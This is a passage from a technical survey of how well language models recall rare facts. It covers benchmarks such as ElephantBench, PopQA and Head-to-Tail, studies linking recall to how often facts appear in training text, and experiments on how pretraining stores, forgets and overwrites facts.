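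Guessing can raise plain accuracy and never lowers it, but it raises F1 only if the guess is likely enough to be right. On average, one more attempt with a chance *p* of being right adds 2*p* to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score when *p* is more than half the current F1. Model B would gain from any guess with more than a 21% chance of being right, so its F1 can rise from answers that are probably wrong.

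Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this kind of scoring is one reason models still make up facts. Developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, so models learn to guess. On that view, Epoch AI's instruction is a good way to measure recall but would be bad to train on.

Some tests report recall and guessing separately. AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, gives an accuracy score and a hallucination rate, which reflects how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. So a model can get much better at declining without getting worse at recalling, and an accuracy score alone won't show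 that improvement.

### Recalling every account of a fact

SimpleQA and FACTS accept one answer per question, but sources often disagree. IMDb gives Mother Teresa's birth date as August 26, 1910, for example, while a poetry website gives August 27. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ElephantBench, a test built from such cases to see whether models can recall both versions.

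The questions come from web pages that a standard quality filter rejects, chosen because developers are less likely to give these pages extra weight in training. A language model compared related pages and marked the pairs that contradicted each other, and a second model turned 4,127 of these conflicts into questions. An AI agent then looked for independent, authoritative support for each answer, and human reviewers checked the results, leaving 1,094 questions.

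Models answer without any sources. If the response contains nothing false, recall is complete when it gives every verified account and partial when it gives only some. Recall fails if the response gives no verified account or any wrong one. The test covered 32 models, including the following six.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
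| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) | 22.5% | 53.0% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B (open-weight) | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The strongest models almost always gave at least one verified account, but gave every verified account only about half the time. An open-weight model ranked first, a big change from DeepSeek R1's position on SimpleQA Verified in 2025.

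Gemini 3.1 Pro failed only 2% of ElephantBench questions but 26% of SimpleQA Verified, which is surprising because ElephantBench is supposed to test rare facts. One likely reason is that ElephantBench didn't remove questions that models could already answer. Another is that a rejected web page can contain a well-known fact, such as Mother Teresa's birthday, and every answer needed support from a source such as Wikipedia. Having two acceptable answers also makes the questions easier. The low failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how well models recall very obscure facts.

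The partial answers are more informative, though a model that leaves out an account may still have stored it. GPT-5.6 Sol's complete-recall rate was 14 points lower when it reasoned less before answering, although the weights were the same. Pan and colleagues also describe two cases that went the other way, in which a model gave both accounts without reasoning but, with reasoning, treated one as the consensus and dropped the other.

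Across all the models, the best response to each question gave every account on 81.2% of questions and at least one account on every question. No model gave every account on the remaining 206 questions, and the missing accounts may be too rare for any of the models to have learned.

The number of pages supporting each account fits this explanation. When the less common account appeared on one standard deviation more pages, complete recall was 15 points higher and partial recall was 15 points lower. When the more common account appeared on more pages, models failed less often but gave more partial answers. These are correlations, and Pan and colleagues counted pages in a public web collection as a stand-in for the models' training text.

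### Asking for everything a model knows

Hu and colleagues used the open listing described earlier to build GPTKB, a database made entirely from the answers of one model, GPT-4o mini. It has more than 100 million triples about roughly 2.9 million entities.

The 100 million triples are far more than any question set could cover, but not all of them are facts the model knows, because it also makes things up. The procedure can compound these errors, since an invented person in one answer can become the subject of the next request. Many of the triples are also hard to check because they concern people and things that are barely documented elsewhere.

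The LM-KBC 2025 challenge, a research competition on building knowledge bases from language models, set a smaller task with known answers. Entrants received a subject and a relation, such as an award and "won by", and had to supply the objects. A pair could have several correct objects or none. Everyone had to use the same open-weight model, Qwen3 8B, without retrieval or fine-tuning, so the facts had to come from the model's weights.

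*Noise or Nuance*, an entry by Clay, Jiménez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, shows how much the score depends on what happens after the model answers. On a sample of 100 pairs, their basic system found 31% of the correct objects, but only 10% of the objects it gave were correct. Together these give an F1 of 0.15.

They then had the same model rate each of its answers three times from 0 to 100, and dropped those that averaged below 50. The share of correct answers rose to 44%, while the share of correct objects found barely changed, at 30.5%. F1 more than doubled to 0.36. At first sight, Qwen3 8B seemed able to recognise most of its own mistakes.

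But many of those mistakes may not have been failures of recall. The basic system used a simple text-matching rule to turn the model's responses into a list of names. When the rule found none, the system asked the model to extract an answer from a response that might not have contained one. With neither this second step nor the filter, 27% of the answers were correct and F1 was 0.28, so removing the step alone gave about 60% of the filter's gain. The share of correct objects found stayed between 27% and 34% in nearly every version, which makes it a better guide than F1 to what this model could recall.

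## How closely does recall follow popularity?

On ElephantBench, models gave both accounts of a disputed fact more often when more web pages supported the less common one. Three studies from 2022 and 2023 found a similar pattern when they measured how much better language models do on facts about popular people and things. Their scores are out of date because the models they tested, up to GPT-3 and GPT-4, are now well behind the best, but researchers have since found the same pattern in newer models whose training text is public. Recall follows popularity closely when averaged over many questions, but much more loosely for any single fact.

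### Counting the documents behind a fact

The most direct way to find out how often a fact appears in a model's training text is to search that text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) did this for Natural Questions and TriviaQA in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They called these the relevant documents, because a text that mentions both the subject and the object of a fact often states the fact.

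A plain text search would confuse the city of Florence with people called Florence. The researchers therefore used an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database, on 2.1 terabytes of text from five collections. If a question named several entities, they used the one that appeared with the answer in the most documents. They dropped questions with no relevant documents, assuming the linker had made a mistake, so the study doesn't measure accuracy on facts that the training text never mentions.

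A manual check of the counts covered one document that the method had counted as relevant for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% had some relevant information. For example, a question might mention both who designed the Chrysler Building and that it was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930, while the document gives only the designer. The method's precision is about 60% if partly relevant documents count, and 33% if they don't.

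The researchers then tested models that had learned from this text, giving them four solved examples in each prompt and scoring answers by exact match. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Accuracy rose by roughly 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents, so a hundred extra documents help a lot with an obscure fact but hardly at all with a famous one. GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 20 billion parameters, showed the same trend, as did both families on Natural Questions.

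Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves. In one test, each person's answer was compared with the other four on Natural Questions items that five people had answered with the source text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. GPT-Neo followed the human pattern when the prompt included the paragraph that contained the answer.

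So questions about rare facts are not harder to understand. But both tests supplied the text, so we can't tell from them whether rare facts are harder to memorise.

### What happens when the documents are deleted

A correlation between the number of relevant documents and accuracy could come from something else that popular facts have in common. To test this, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text. They grouped TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), picked 100 from each group, deleted every relevant document for those questions and trained the model again from scratch on what was left.

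The new model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models scored about the same on questions that had few, because the first model already got most of those wrong.

This is good evidence that the first model's correct answers about well-documented facts depended on those documents. If the model had mostly been guessing from names, or if the questions were easy, deleting the documents should have made little difference.

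The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the new model had less text and fewer training steps, which made it slightly worse overall. The researchers compared the models only on the questions whose documents they had deleted, but that doesn't separate the effect of losing those documents from the effect of less training. Deleting a random 30% of C4 would have been a useful control. Deleting every document that mentions both Dante and Florence also removes a lot of other text about Dante, so we can't tell how much of the drop in recall came from losing the statement of his birthplace.

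The experiment also provides little evidence about why models fail on rare facts, because it tested the effect of removing thousands of documents. Finding out whether a model fails on a fact because it is rare would require adding documents about that fact and checking whether the model learns it.

### The quadrillion-parameter estimate

Kandpal and colleagues also asked how large a model would have to be to do well on rare facts. They plotted BLOOM's accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of its parameter count. The relationship was close to linear (R² = 0.98), so each tenfold increase in size added about the same number of percentage points.

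They then extended the line to estimate how large a model would need to be to match the accuracy of people, or of a strong question-answering system trained for the task. They give the size as a quadrillion parameters (10¹⁵) in the paper's introduction, but as more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) in the section with the calculation. These figures are over 5,000 times and over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model.

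Even without that mismatch, the estimate would be very uncertain, because a small error in the line's slope changes it greatly. If each tenfold increase in size added 20% more points than the line assumes, the estimate would fall from 10¹⁸ to below 10¹⁷. The line also assumes that everything except size stays as it was for BLOOM, including the training text and method. The estimate is best read as showing that making BLOOM bigger, with no other changes, would be an impractical way to teach it rare facts.

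The researchers didn't expect more text to help much either, because a fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in the others. They counted the relevant documents for each TriviaQA question in the five collections, and the rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

### PopQA and page views

*When Not to Trust Language Models*, which introduced PopQA, measured popularity by page views of the subject's Wikipedia article instead of by counting relevant documents. Page views can be looked up from the question alone, while counting relevant documents also requires the answer.

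To build PopQA, the researchers took facts about 16 relations from Wikidata, including occupation, birthplace, director and capital, and turned each fact into a question with a fixed template. A random sample would have contained almost only obscure subjects, so they sampled popular ones more heavily. They then tested ten models and accepted any response that contained a correct answer. GPT-3 got 35% of the questions right, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo got 25%.

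On the 4,000 least popular questions, model size made little difference. GPT-Neo answered 15% correctly with 6 billion parameters and 16% with 20 billion, and the much larger GPT-3 version davinci-003 answered 19% correctly. Nearly all the improvement from size was on questions about popular subjects, especially those with more than 10,000 page views a month. The researchers concluded that larger models can recall facts that are somewhat less popular, but that no model of a practical size would recall much of the long tail.

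The comparison with GPT-3 doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because GPT-3 was trained on different text and its prompt had no solved examples, while GPT-Neo's had 15.

Kandpal and colleagues had concluded that size helps a lot with rare facts, which seems to contradict the PopQA results. Part of the explanation is probably that the two studies used "rare" differently. Natural Questions comes from real searches, so even its rarest facts are ones somebody wanted to know, while PopQA includes subjects that hardly anyone looks up. The results also conflict less than the conclusions do. In the trend Kandpal and colleagues found, a model would need a quadrillion parameters to reach human accuracy, so accuracy rises very slowly with size. Later scaling evidence qualifies both forecasts, and *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) combines model size and topic frequency in one formula.

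### Why some relations hardly depend on popularity

The link between page views and accuracy varied a lot by relation. For questions such as "In what country is [place]?", accuracy was high and popularity made no visible difference. This is probably because models can guess a country from the name of the place, just as BERT could guess an actor's native language. Results for sports questions were similar, and for colours the models often gave a common answer such as red. Directors, authors and occupations are much harder to guess. Accuracy on them was lower, and in the larger models it rose clearly with popularity.

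The 15% to 19% accuracy on the least popular questions therefore probably includes quite a few correct guesses, so the models' actual recall of obscure facts may have been even lower.

Across PopQA, the correlation between the logarithm of page views and whether an answer was right was about 0.4 for davinci-003 and 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation, but the relationship is stronger than that sounds. Each answer is either right or wrong, so popularity couldn't predict every one even if it completely determined the chance of a right answer.

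### When a retrieved paragraph helps

On PopQA, davinci-003 scored 7 points higher when a search program added one Wikipedia paragraph to the prompt for each question. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a GPT-Neo model with only 2.7 billion parameters did better with a retrieved paragraph than davinci-003 did without one.

The paragraph helped much less on popular subjects, and sometimes it did harm. The table shows how davinci-003 did on all of PopQA with and without the paragraph. The last column shows how often the paragraph contained the answer.

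| davinci-003 was right | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both with and without the paragraph | 24% | 83% |
| Only with the paragraph | 17% | 88% |
| Only without the paragraph | 10% | 14% |
| Neither time | 49% | 11% |

For one question in ten, the retrieved paragraph turned a right answer into a wrong one, usually because the search had found the wrong page. The model correctly named Sanjay Leela Bhansali as the director of the film *Black*, but answered "Noel Black" when given a paragraph about a director of that name. It also correctly identified Michael Shelley as a singer-songwriter, but got his occupation wrong when given a paragraph about a mathematician with the same name.

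The best system searched only when the subject's page views fell below a threshold, which the researchers set separately for each relation. It got 46.5% of PopQA right, 5.3 points more than any system that treated every question alike. Popularity was therefore useful for deciding when to search, even though it is a poor predictor of any single answer.

### Head, torso and tail

*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) divides the subjects of its 18,171 questions into three groups. It ranks entities by popularity and cuts the list so that each group has a third of the total popularity. For example, suppose one entity has a popularity score of 8, another has 4, two have 2 each and eight have 1 each. The total is 24, so the first entity is the head, the next three are the torso and the last eight are the tail.

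With real data, the groups are extremely unequal in size. The researchers measured the popularity of films and other titles by their number of IMDb votes, and found 767 titles in the head, 4,113 in the torso and about 7.5 million in the tail. They used Goodreads ratings for books and citations for academic articles. For the remaining half of the questions, which cover general topics, they counted how many triples mention the entity in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia.

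The first version of *Head-to-Tail* tested 14 models, and an update added GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. All the models did worse on the tail than on the head. The prompt told them to answer "unsure" if they didn't know, and the last two columns show how often they did so or gave no answer.

| Model | Head, correct | Torso, correct | Tail, correct | Head, no answer | Tail, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
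| GPT-4 | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% | 36.3% | 65.1% |
| ChatGPT | 29.4% | 21.9% | 9.5% | 53.3% | 80.1% |
| LLaMA 33B | 26.0% | 19.8% | 8.8% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 16.2% | 13.2% | 6.1% | 53.5% | 55.4% |

GPT-4's accuracy fell by half from head to tail, but it also declined to answer far more often on the tail. When it did answer, it was right 63% of the time on the head and 54% on the tail, so some of the drop may reflect caution rather than missing knowledge.

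LLaMA 33B is a better test of recall because it answered almost everything, and its accuracy fell by about two thirds.

GPT-4's scores also depended heavily on the topic. For films and other IMDb questions, it scored 59.3% on the head, 55.0% on the torso and 10.9% on the tail. For academic questions, it scored only 15.8% even on the head. The head contains the entities that are most popular for their kind, and a highly cited article is still obscure compared with a hit film. For books, GPT-4 did slightly better on the torso (24.3%) than on the head (22.8%).

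The researchers also grouped the relations in the general questions by how common they are in DBpedia, and found no consistent effect on accuracy. ChatGPT did a little better on rare relations and GPT-4 did a little worse. This fits PopQA, where the relations differed mainly in how easy they were to guess.

Larger models weren't reliably more accurate here either. LLaMA 65B answered 17.8% of all questions correctly, and LLaMA 33B, trained on the same text, answered 18.2%.

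### Newer models with open training data

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training text of its OLMo models, so researchers can repeat this kind of study on newer models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the object. Across all the languages, the logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled a fact.

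The 0.93 isn't comparable to the 0.4 in PopQA because it relates frequency to the share of facts recalled, which smooths out individual hits and misses. It also mixes languages, and English facts are both the most common in the training text and the easiest for the model.

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict individual answers. For each language, they looked for the document count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. For English the cutoff was 108 documents, and the resulting rule was right 82% of the time. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting that it recalls every fact would be right about as often. Nearly all of these facts are frequent, and many are as well known as the capital of France, so frequency doesn't help much in predicting which ones the model will recall.

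The rule was less accurate in languages that share the Latin alphabet with English, such as Spanish (60%) and Catalan (63%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to transfer from English. A model may answer a question in Catalan correctly even if few Catalan documents state the fact, because many English ones do. Counting documents in only one language can therefore greatly underestimate how often a fact appears in the training data.

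*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 with multiple-choice questions about passages from its training text. The study compared frequently mentioned entities with entities whose names appear exactly once in the whole training text.

| OLMo 2 size | Frequent entities | Entities seen once |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 86.5% | 53.6% |
| 13 billion | 87.7% | 60.9% |
| 32 billion | 92.2% | 68.2% |

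A model got more than half of the questions right about entities it had seen once, but such scores are probably well above what the models could recall without options. Each question had only four options, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 33% even on questions about news events that happened after its release. It had failed those questions when it had to write out the answer. The count is also imperfect, because Ye and colleagues searched for exact names and would have missed other ways of referring to an entity. Still, the gap between the two groups is too large to come from these problems alone.

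### Which measure of popularity works best?

These studies measured popularity in several ways, and each measure has its own weakness.

| Measure | What it counts for "Where was Dante born?" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | Visits to Dante's Wikipedia page | The same for every fact about Dante |
| Database count | Triples that include Dante | A poor guide to how often training text mentions him |
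| Subject count | Documents that mention Dante | Many don't mention his birthplace |
| Answer count | Documents that mention Florence | Many don't mention Dante |
| Co-occurrence count | Documents that mention both | Requires the training text, and some documents don't state the fact |

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, compared most of these measures on the same questions. They trained small models, with up to 1 billion parameters, on English Wikipedia text in which software had marked every mention of an entity it could find, including indirect ones such as "the team". When they tested the largest model on PopQA, its accuracy correlated more strongly with the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer than with any other measure, including page views for either one and counts of passages that mention only one. The same held for models trained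 on a wider range of text.

This agrees with what Kandpal and colleagues found earlier. Counts of documents that mention only the question entity, or only the answer, also predicted accuracy at first, but not among questions where the two appeared together in fewer than five documents. These counts had seemed to work only because common entities appear alongside many others.

Database counts are the weakest stand-in for how often an entity appears in training text. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.29 between how often entities appear in Wikidata and how often they appear in Dolma, OLMo's training text. *Head-to-Tail* used a similar count, from DBpedia, for half of its questions, so some of its "tail" entities may be fairly common in training text. This may partly explain why GPT-4 did much better on the tail of the general questions (27.3%)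 than on the tail of the film questions.

Even co-occurrence counts depend on how well the search works. Infini-gram, a popular tool for searching training text, looks for exact sequences of words, so a search for "Buffalo" returns the city, the football team and the animal. Gottesman and colleagues tested simple searches like this on 1,000 entities. Up to 16% of the passages found were about something else when they searched for the full official name, and up to 73% were when they added nicknames and ignored capital letters. The share stayed below 3% with their marked-up text. Liu and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both used text searches, so their counts include some of these errors.

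Co-occurrence counts are clearly better when a model's training text is open, but page views are still the practical choice for a closed model such as GPT-5. Page views work well for comparing large groups of questions.

Mention counts don't explain why a model recalls frequent facts better. A fact that appears in a thousand documents also appears in many different wordings, at many points in training, and often concerns someone who is mentioned in many other contexts. Any of these differences could matter as much as the number of repetitions. For example, Gottesman and colleagues found that among facts with many mentions, the ones their model got right were more often stated with both names in full. Counts also can't establish whether a model failed to store a rare fact or stored it but couldn't retrieve it. Calderon and colleagues found that models do worse on unpopular facts even among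 those they have encoded.

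## Why does training store rare facts poorly?

Training stores rare facts poorly partly because a single mention of a fact has little effect. Each mention shifts the model's weights slightly towards the right answer, and training on other text undoes much of that shift before the next mention. Researchers have mostly studied this with invented people and events, which appear only where the researchers put them. Real facts are hard to follow through training because, as Gottesman and colleagues point out, training text rarely comes with a record of where each fact appears.

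### What one mention does

Suppose the training text contains "Dante was born in Florence", and the model currently gives "Florence" a probability of 2% after "Dante was born in". The training program computes a loss, the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is 3.9 here and would be 0.7 if the probability were 50%. For every weight, the program works out whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss, then moves the weight a small step in that direction.

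The sentence about Dante changes the weights only slightly because training makes one update per batch, using the average loss over the whole batch. For the OLMo models, a batch is 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, and "Florence" is one of them. Most of the others have nothing to do with Dante, and some push the same weights in other directions. Later batches do too, and nothing in the training procedure protects the earlier change.

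In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured how models gain and lose factual knowledge during training. They resumed training OLMo models that had already processed about 170 billion, 500 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens. Into the normal training text they inserted 120 passages, written by GPT-4, about things that don't exist, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars. Forty passages appeared ten times word for word, once every 100 updates. Another forty appeared ten times in different wordings, and the last forty appeared once.

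For each passage, the researchers tracked the probability of the right ending for 15 test sentences. Five were copied from the passage, five were rewordings of those, and five required combining several of its statements. Each mention raised the probability almost immediately, most for the copied sentences and least for the ones that combined statements. The probability then fell until the next mention. Models later in pretraining gained no more from a mention than models at an earlier stage, so extra training text probably helps by supplying more mentions rather than by making the model learn faster.

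### How quickly the gain disappears

After the last mention, the share of the gain that remained, *R*, fell in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the amount of training since then:

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

The constant *a* is the share of the gain lost with every tenfold increase in training. The table gives *a* for the 7-billion-parameter model that had already processed 500 billion tokens. The last two columns show where the line reaches zero and the model would have lost the whole gain.

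| Test sentence | Lost per tenfold, same text | Lost per tenfold, reworded text | All lost after, same text | All lost after, reworded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 25% | 21% | 105 billion tokens | 234 billion |
| Reworded | 25% | 23% | 95 billion | 87 billion |
| Combines statements | 20% | 15% | 209 billion | 759 billion |

Identical repeats produced bigger jumps than reworded ones, but the model also forgot them faster. After 2,000 updates, the two groups were at a similar level.

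Chang and colleagues use these results to propose a "learnability threshold", the gap between mentions at which the model loses everything it gained from the first by the time of the second. At gaps this long or longer, the gains can't build up, however long training lasts. If the threshold were 100 billion tokens, a fact spread evenly through 3 trillion tokens of text would need about 30 mentions for the model to have a chance of learning it.

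Even partial forgetting between mentions can keep a model from learning a fact. Suppose, for illustration, that the right answer starts with a probability of 0.1% and each mention doubles it. With no forgetting, the probability passes 50% at the ninth mention. If the model loses half of its accumulated doublings before each new mention, the total never exceeds two, and the probability never exceeds 0.4%.

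The threshold is uncertain. Chang and colleagues followed the models for only 1,500 updates (about 6 billion tokens) after the last mention, so the estimated points of total loss lie at least 14 times further out than anything they observed. Forgetting may well slow down before then. OLMo 2's multiple-choice scores on entities it had seen once suggest that a single mention can have an effect that lasts through the rest of pretraining. Chang and colleagues also measured only the probability of the right ending, not when the model would start giving it as an answer.

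The forgetting seems to depend more on how many times training updates the weights than on how much text the model sees. A test suggests that with batches one-sixteenth the size, the model would lose the gain on copied sentences after about 3 billion tokens instead of 105 billion. The difference in updates is much smaller, roughly 11,000 instead of 25,000.

### Learning where to look

Chang and colleagues started from models that had already learned a great deal. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues instead trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and current city. They tested the models on each person's facts using sentence patterns left out of that person's training biographies, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

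At first, the models learned only how common each answer was. Their performance then stayed flat for a long time, at the best level possible from knowing these frequencies but nothing about any individual. The models started to link people to their own facts only after this flat period, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

The researchers think the cause lies in attention, the part of the network that moves information between positions in the text. To learn from "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai", training has to carry the error at "Shanghai" back to the weights that process the name. Until the model attends to the name when it predicts the city, much of the correction goes to weights that handle irrelevant words. When they gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had finished this stage, the flat period disappeared.

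A model will probably retain nothing usable from a fact it sees only once, during the flat period. In a large model, though, training on common names should establish the link for relations like birthplace early in pretraining, so the flat period probably harms recall most for unusual relations.

When some people appeared more often than others, the flat period got shorter, but the models learned more slowly about the rarest people. The flat period was shortest when mentions followed a power law with an exponent between 0.6 and 0.8, slightly more even than Zipf's law. The best results came from training on a small group first and then on everyone equally.

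### Overwriting

Zucchet and colleagues also took models that had learned facts about one set of people and continued training them on new people only. Within a few hundred updates, performance on the original people collapsed, while the models had learned very little about the new ones.

The attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse, and the researchers then reproduced the main effects in a tiny network with no attention. So the damage is probably in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Earlier research had located much of a model's factual memory in these layers. New facts seem to change the same weights that hold old ones.

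Keeping some of the original people in the training mix didn't prevent the initial drop, but it helped the models recover part of what they had lost. Well-known facts keep appearing throughout pretraining, so models relearn them in the same way, but a rare fact may never appear again.

These experiments are good evidence that overwriting happens, but they probably exaggerate its speed. They switch suddenly to new people, whereas ordinary pretraining mixes thousands of topics in every batch.

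### One biography, repeated hundreds of times

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found in *Physics of Language Models* that repeating one text about a rare person many times is not enough to make a model recall facts about that person reliably. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters from scratch on one six-sentence biography for each of 100,000 invented people, going over the set 540 times. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

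The model could recite the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It got 33% of the birth date questions right, where the date always came right after the name in the biographies, and did poorly on everything else. A model with 682 million parameters, trained for 1,350 passes through the data, did no better, so the failure wasn't due to a lack of capacity.

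The researchers then varied how the training text presented each person.

| Training text for each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, with the sentences shuffled five ways | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one fixed biography per person, the classifiers predicted the employer with only about 2% accuracy until the words just before it, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to the combination of birth date, city and university that came before it, rather than to the name, which is all that a question supplies. With five shuffled wordings per person, the classifiers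 could predict all six facts almost perfectly before the first fact appeared.

This matches the earlier result with BART, which could recite passages but rarely answer questions about them. Rare facts in real text are often mentioned only a few times and in only a few wordings, so both could make them harder to recall.

However, the same researchers found that data about other people can make up for a lack of rewording. They added another 100,000 invented people, whom they called celebrities, with five shuffled biographies each. Accuracy on people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own text had not changed. Ordinary encyclopedic text didn't have this effect. Training on the celebrities seems to have taught the model to attach facts to names in general.

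Web text includes plenty about celebrities, so a lack of rewording is probably not the main reason models trained on it fail on rare facts. But the celebrity result doesn't show that one mention is enough, because the models in that experiment trained on the same biographies many times, while an obscure web page may appear only once in training.

### Giving every fact a turn

In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) trained models directly on 46 million Wikidata facts covering 10.5 million entities, which removed much of the imbalance between common and rare facts in web text. They wrote each fact in the same format, with labels for the subject and relation, and the model had to supply the object. Facts that were difficult for the model were more likely to be picked for further training.

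The models had already been through normal pretraining. The researchers tested them on 10,000 facts chosen at random from those the models had trained on, and scored how closely each answer overlapped with the correct text. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 81.6%, and T5-large scored 63.1%. In a smaller trial with about 426,000 facts, T5-base, a smaller model, scored above 95%.

All the models did worse on facts about rare entities and rare relations (the 15% with the fewest occurrences in the dataset) than on popular ones (the top 5%). Since the training procedure favoured difficult facts, this gap can't come simply from the models training on rare facts less often.

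There are two likely reasons for this, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Pretraining had probably already taught the models many of the popular facts. Some popular relations are also easy to guess. For example, it is easier to guess that Linlithgow Burgh Halls is an instance of a town hall than to guess the external auditor of an Australian government department.

Training on the Wikidata facts did help with ordinary questions. After further fine-tuning on 80% of PopQA, models that had trained on those facts did better on the rest of the dataset than models that hadn't. So the models could use some facts learned in one rigid format to answer questions in another, though the practice questions covered the same 16 relations as the test.

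### Competition from better-known facts

A model may also miss a rare fact because a more common one fits the same question. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) summarises a 2025 account of this by Zhang and colleagues, the law of knowledge overshadowing. According to this law, popular knowledge suppresses less popular knowledge, and the rate of made-up answers rises in proportion to the logarithm of popularity, presumably the popularity of the suppressing knowledge.

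On this view, a model can have some memory of a rare fact and still answer wrongly, because a stronger association outweighs it when the model chooses its next token. This could be why BERT ranks Rome just above Florence, the correct answer, as the composer Conti's birthplace.

The experiments with invented people partly support this account. Zucchet and colleagues found that models learn the common answers first, so they have to override a default to learn each individual fact. They also found that as soon as a model learned about the people in its training set, it started giving confident wrong answers about people it had never seen.

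But in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, including well-covered people in the training data improved answers about poorly covered ones instead of suppressing them. This may be because the invented people had unique names and randomly assigned facts, so one person's details didn't compete directly with another's as answers to the same question. Overshadowing should matter most when a rare entity resembles a famous one, for example by sharing a surname.

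A good test would keep the number of mentions of a rare fact fixed and add mentions of a similar but more popular fact. Zucchet and colleagues' uneven training sets don't do this, because they include more mentions of common people and fewer mentions of rare ones.

Li also cites Badhe and colleagues (2026), whose list of causes includes "gradient dilution", where a rare fact contributes only a tiny share of each update, and interference between the model's internal representations of different entities.

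### Training without names

In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (July 2026), Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues tested what happens when names are removed from training text. A program replaced the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders such as PERSON184, but kept dates and numbers. Each placeholder stayed the same within a document but had no connection to any other document, so a model could learn that somebody was born somewhere without learning who or where.

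The researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in this masking, then fine-tuned both on each test. At 1.7 billion parameters and 2.5 billion tokens of training text, the normal model scored 34.7% on LAMA without documents and the masked one scored 3.9%. On SQuAD questions without their passages, the scores were 33.4% and 1.8%. When the researchers supplied the relevant text, the masked model did slightly better on both tests.

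The collapse is weak evidence about what the masked models stored, because the same program also masked the test questions. A model cannot identify the person in a question about PERSON1, whatever its weights contain. The result does confirm that recall in the normal models depends on names, and the masked models' good scores with text supplied show that they hadn't simply failed to learn language.

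The program also missed 10% to 13% of entity mentions, and the researchers think these were disproportionately rare names. These misses could have been a natural test of whether a model can learn a rare fact from a few stray mentions, but LAMA and SQuAD mostly cover better-known things.

The normal models' results are more useful for understanding rare facts. When the researchers switched from 2.5 billion training tokens, nearly 90% of them from Wikipedia, to 10 billion from a broader mixture, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's LAMA score fell from 34.7% to 27.3%. With 20 billion tokens, it was 33.8%. Recall probably fell at 10 billion tokens because the facts in LAMA, which come largely from Wikipedia, made up a smaller share of the text.

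### The share of facts seen only once

Models also make errors about facts that the training text doesn't state. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) prove that even a model with a perfect memory will make such errors at a certain rate if it has only had pretraining, and that this rate depends on how many facts appear in the training text exactly once. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to cover questions and the answer "I don't know".

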